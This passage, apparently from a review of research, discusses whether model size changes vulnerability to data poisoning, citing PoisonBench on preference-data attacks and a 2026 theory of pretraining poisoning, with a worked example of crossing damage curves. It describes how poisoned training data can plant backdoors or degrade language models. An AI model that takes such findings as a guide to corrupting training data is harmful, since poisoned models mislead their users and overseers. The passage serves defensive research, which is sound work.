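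These models come from different families, with different pretraining and safety training, which could hide a modest effect of size. Still, any such effect is evidently smaller than the differences between families and between types of attack, so parameter count is a poor guide to a particular model's vulnerability.

PoisonBench, a benchmark that Tingchen Fu and colleagues published in 2024, tests attacks on preference data, the data used to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Fu and colleagues found that adding parameters does not in itself make models more resistant. This means that size cannot be relied on as a defence, but it does not show that larger models are easier to poison.

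The amount of poison can also determine which of two models looks more sensitive. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much random corruption of the training data, a form of indiscriminate rather than backdoor poisoning, harms a language model on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was close to Cε^q, where ε is the poison fraction, and both C and q were higher in larger models.

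Such curves can cross. If the damage at poison fraction ε is ε in a small model and 2ε^1.2 in a large one, the damage is greater in the large model when ε is above about 3% and smaller when it is below. If backdoors behave similarly, researchers who test a single poison fraction could find that size helps the attacker, hurts the attacker or makes no difference, depending on the fraction they choose.
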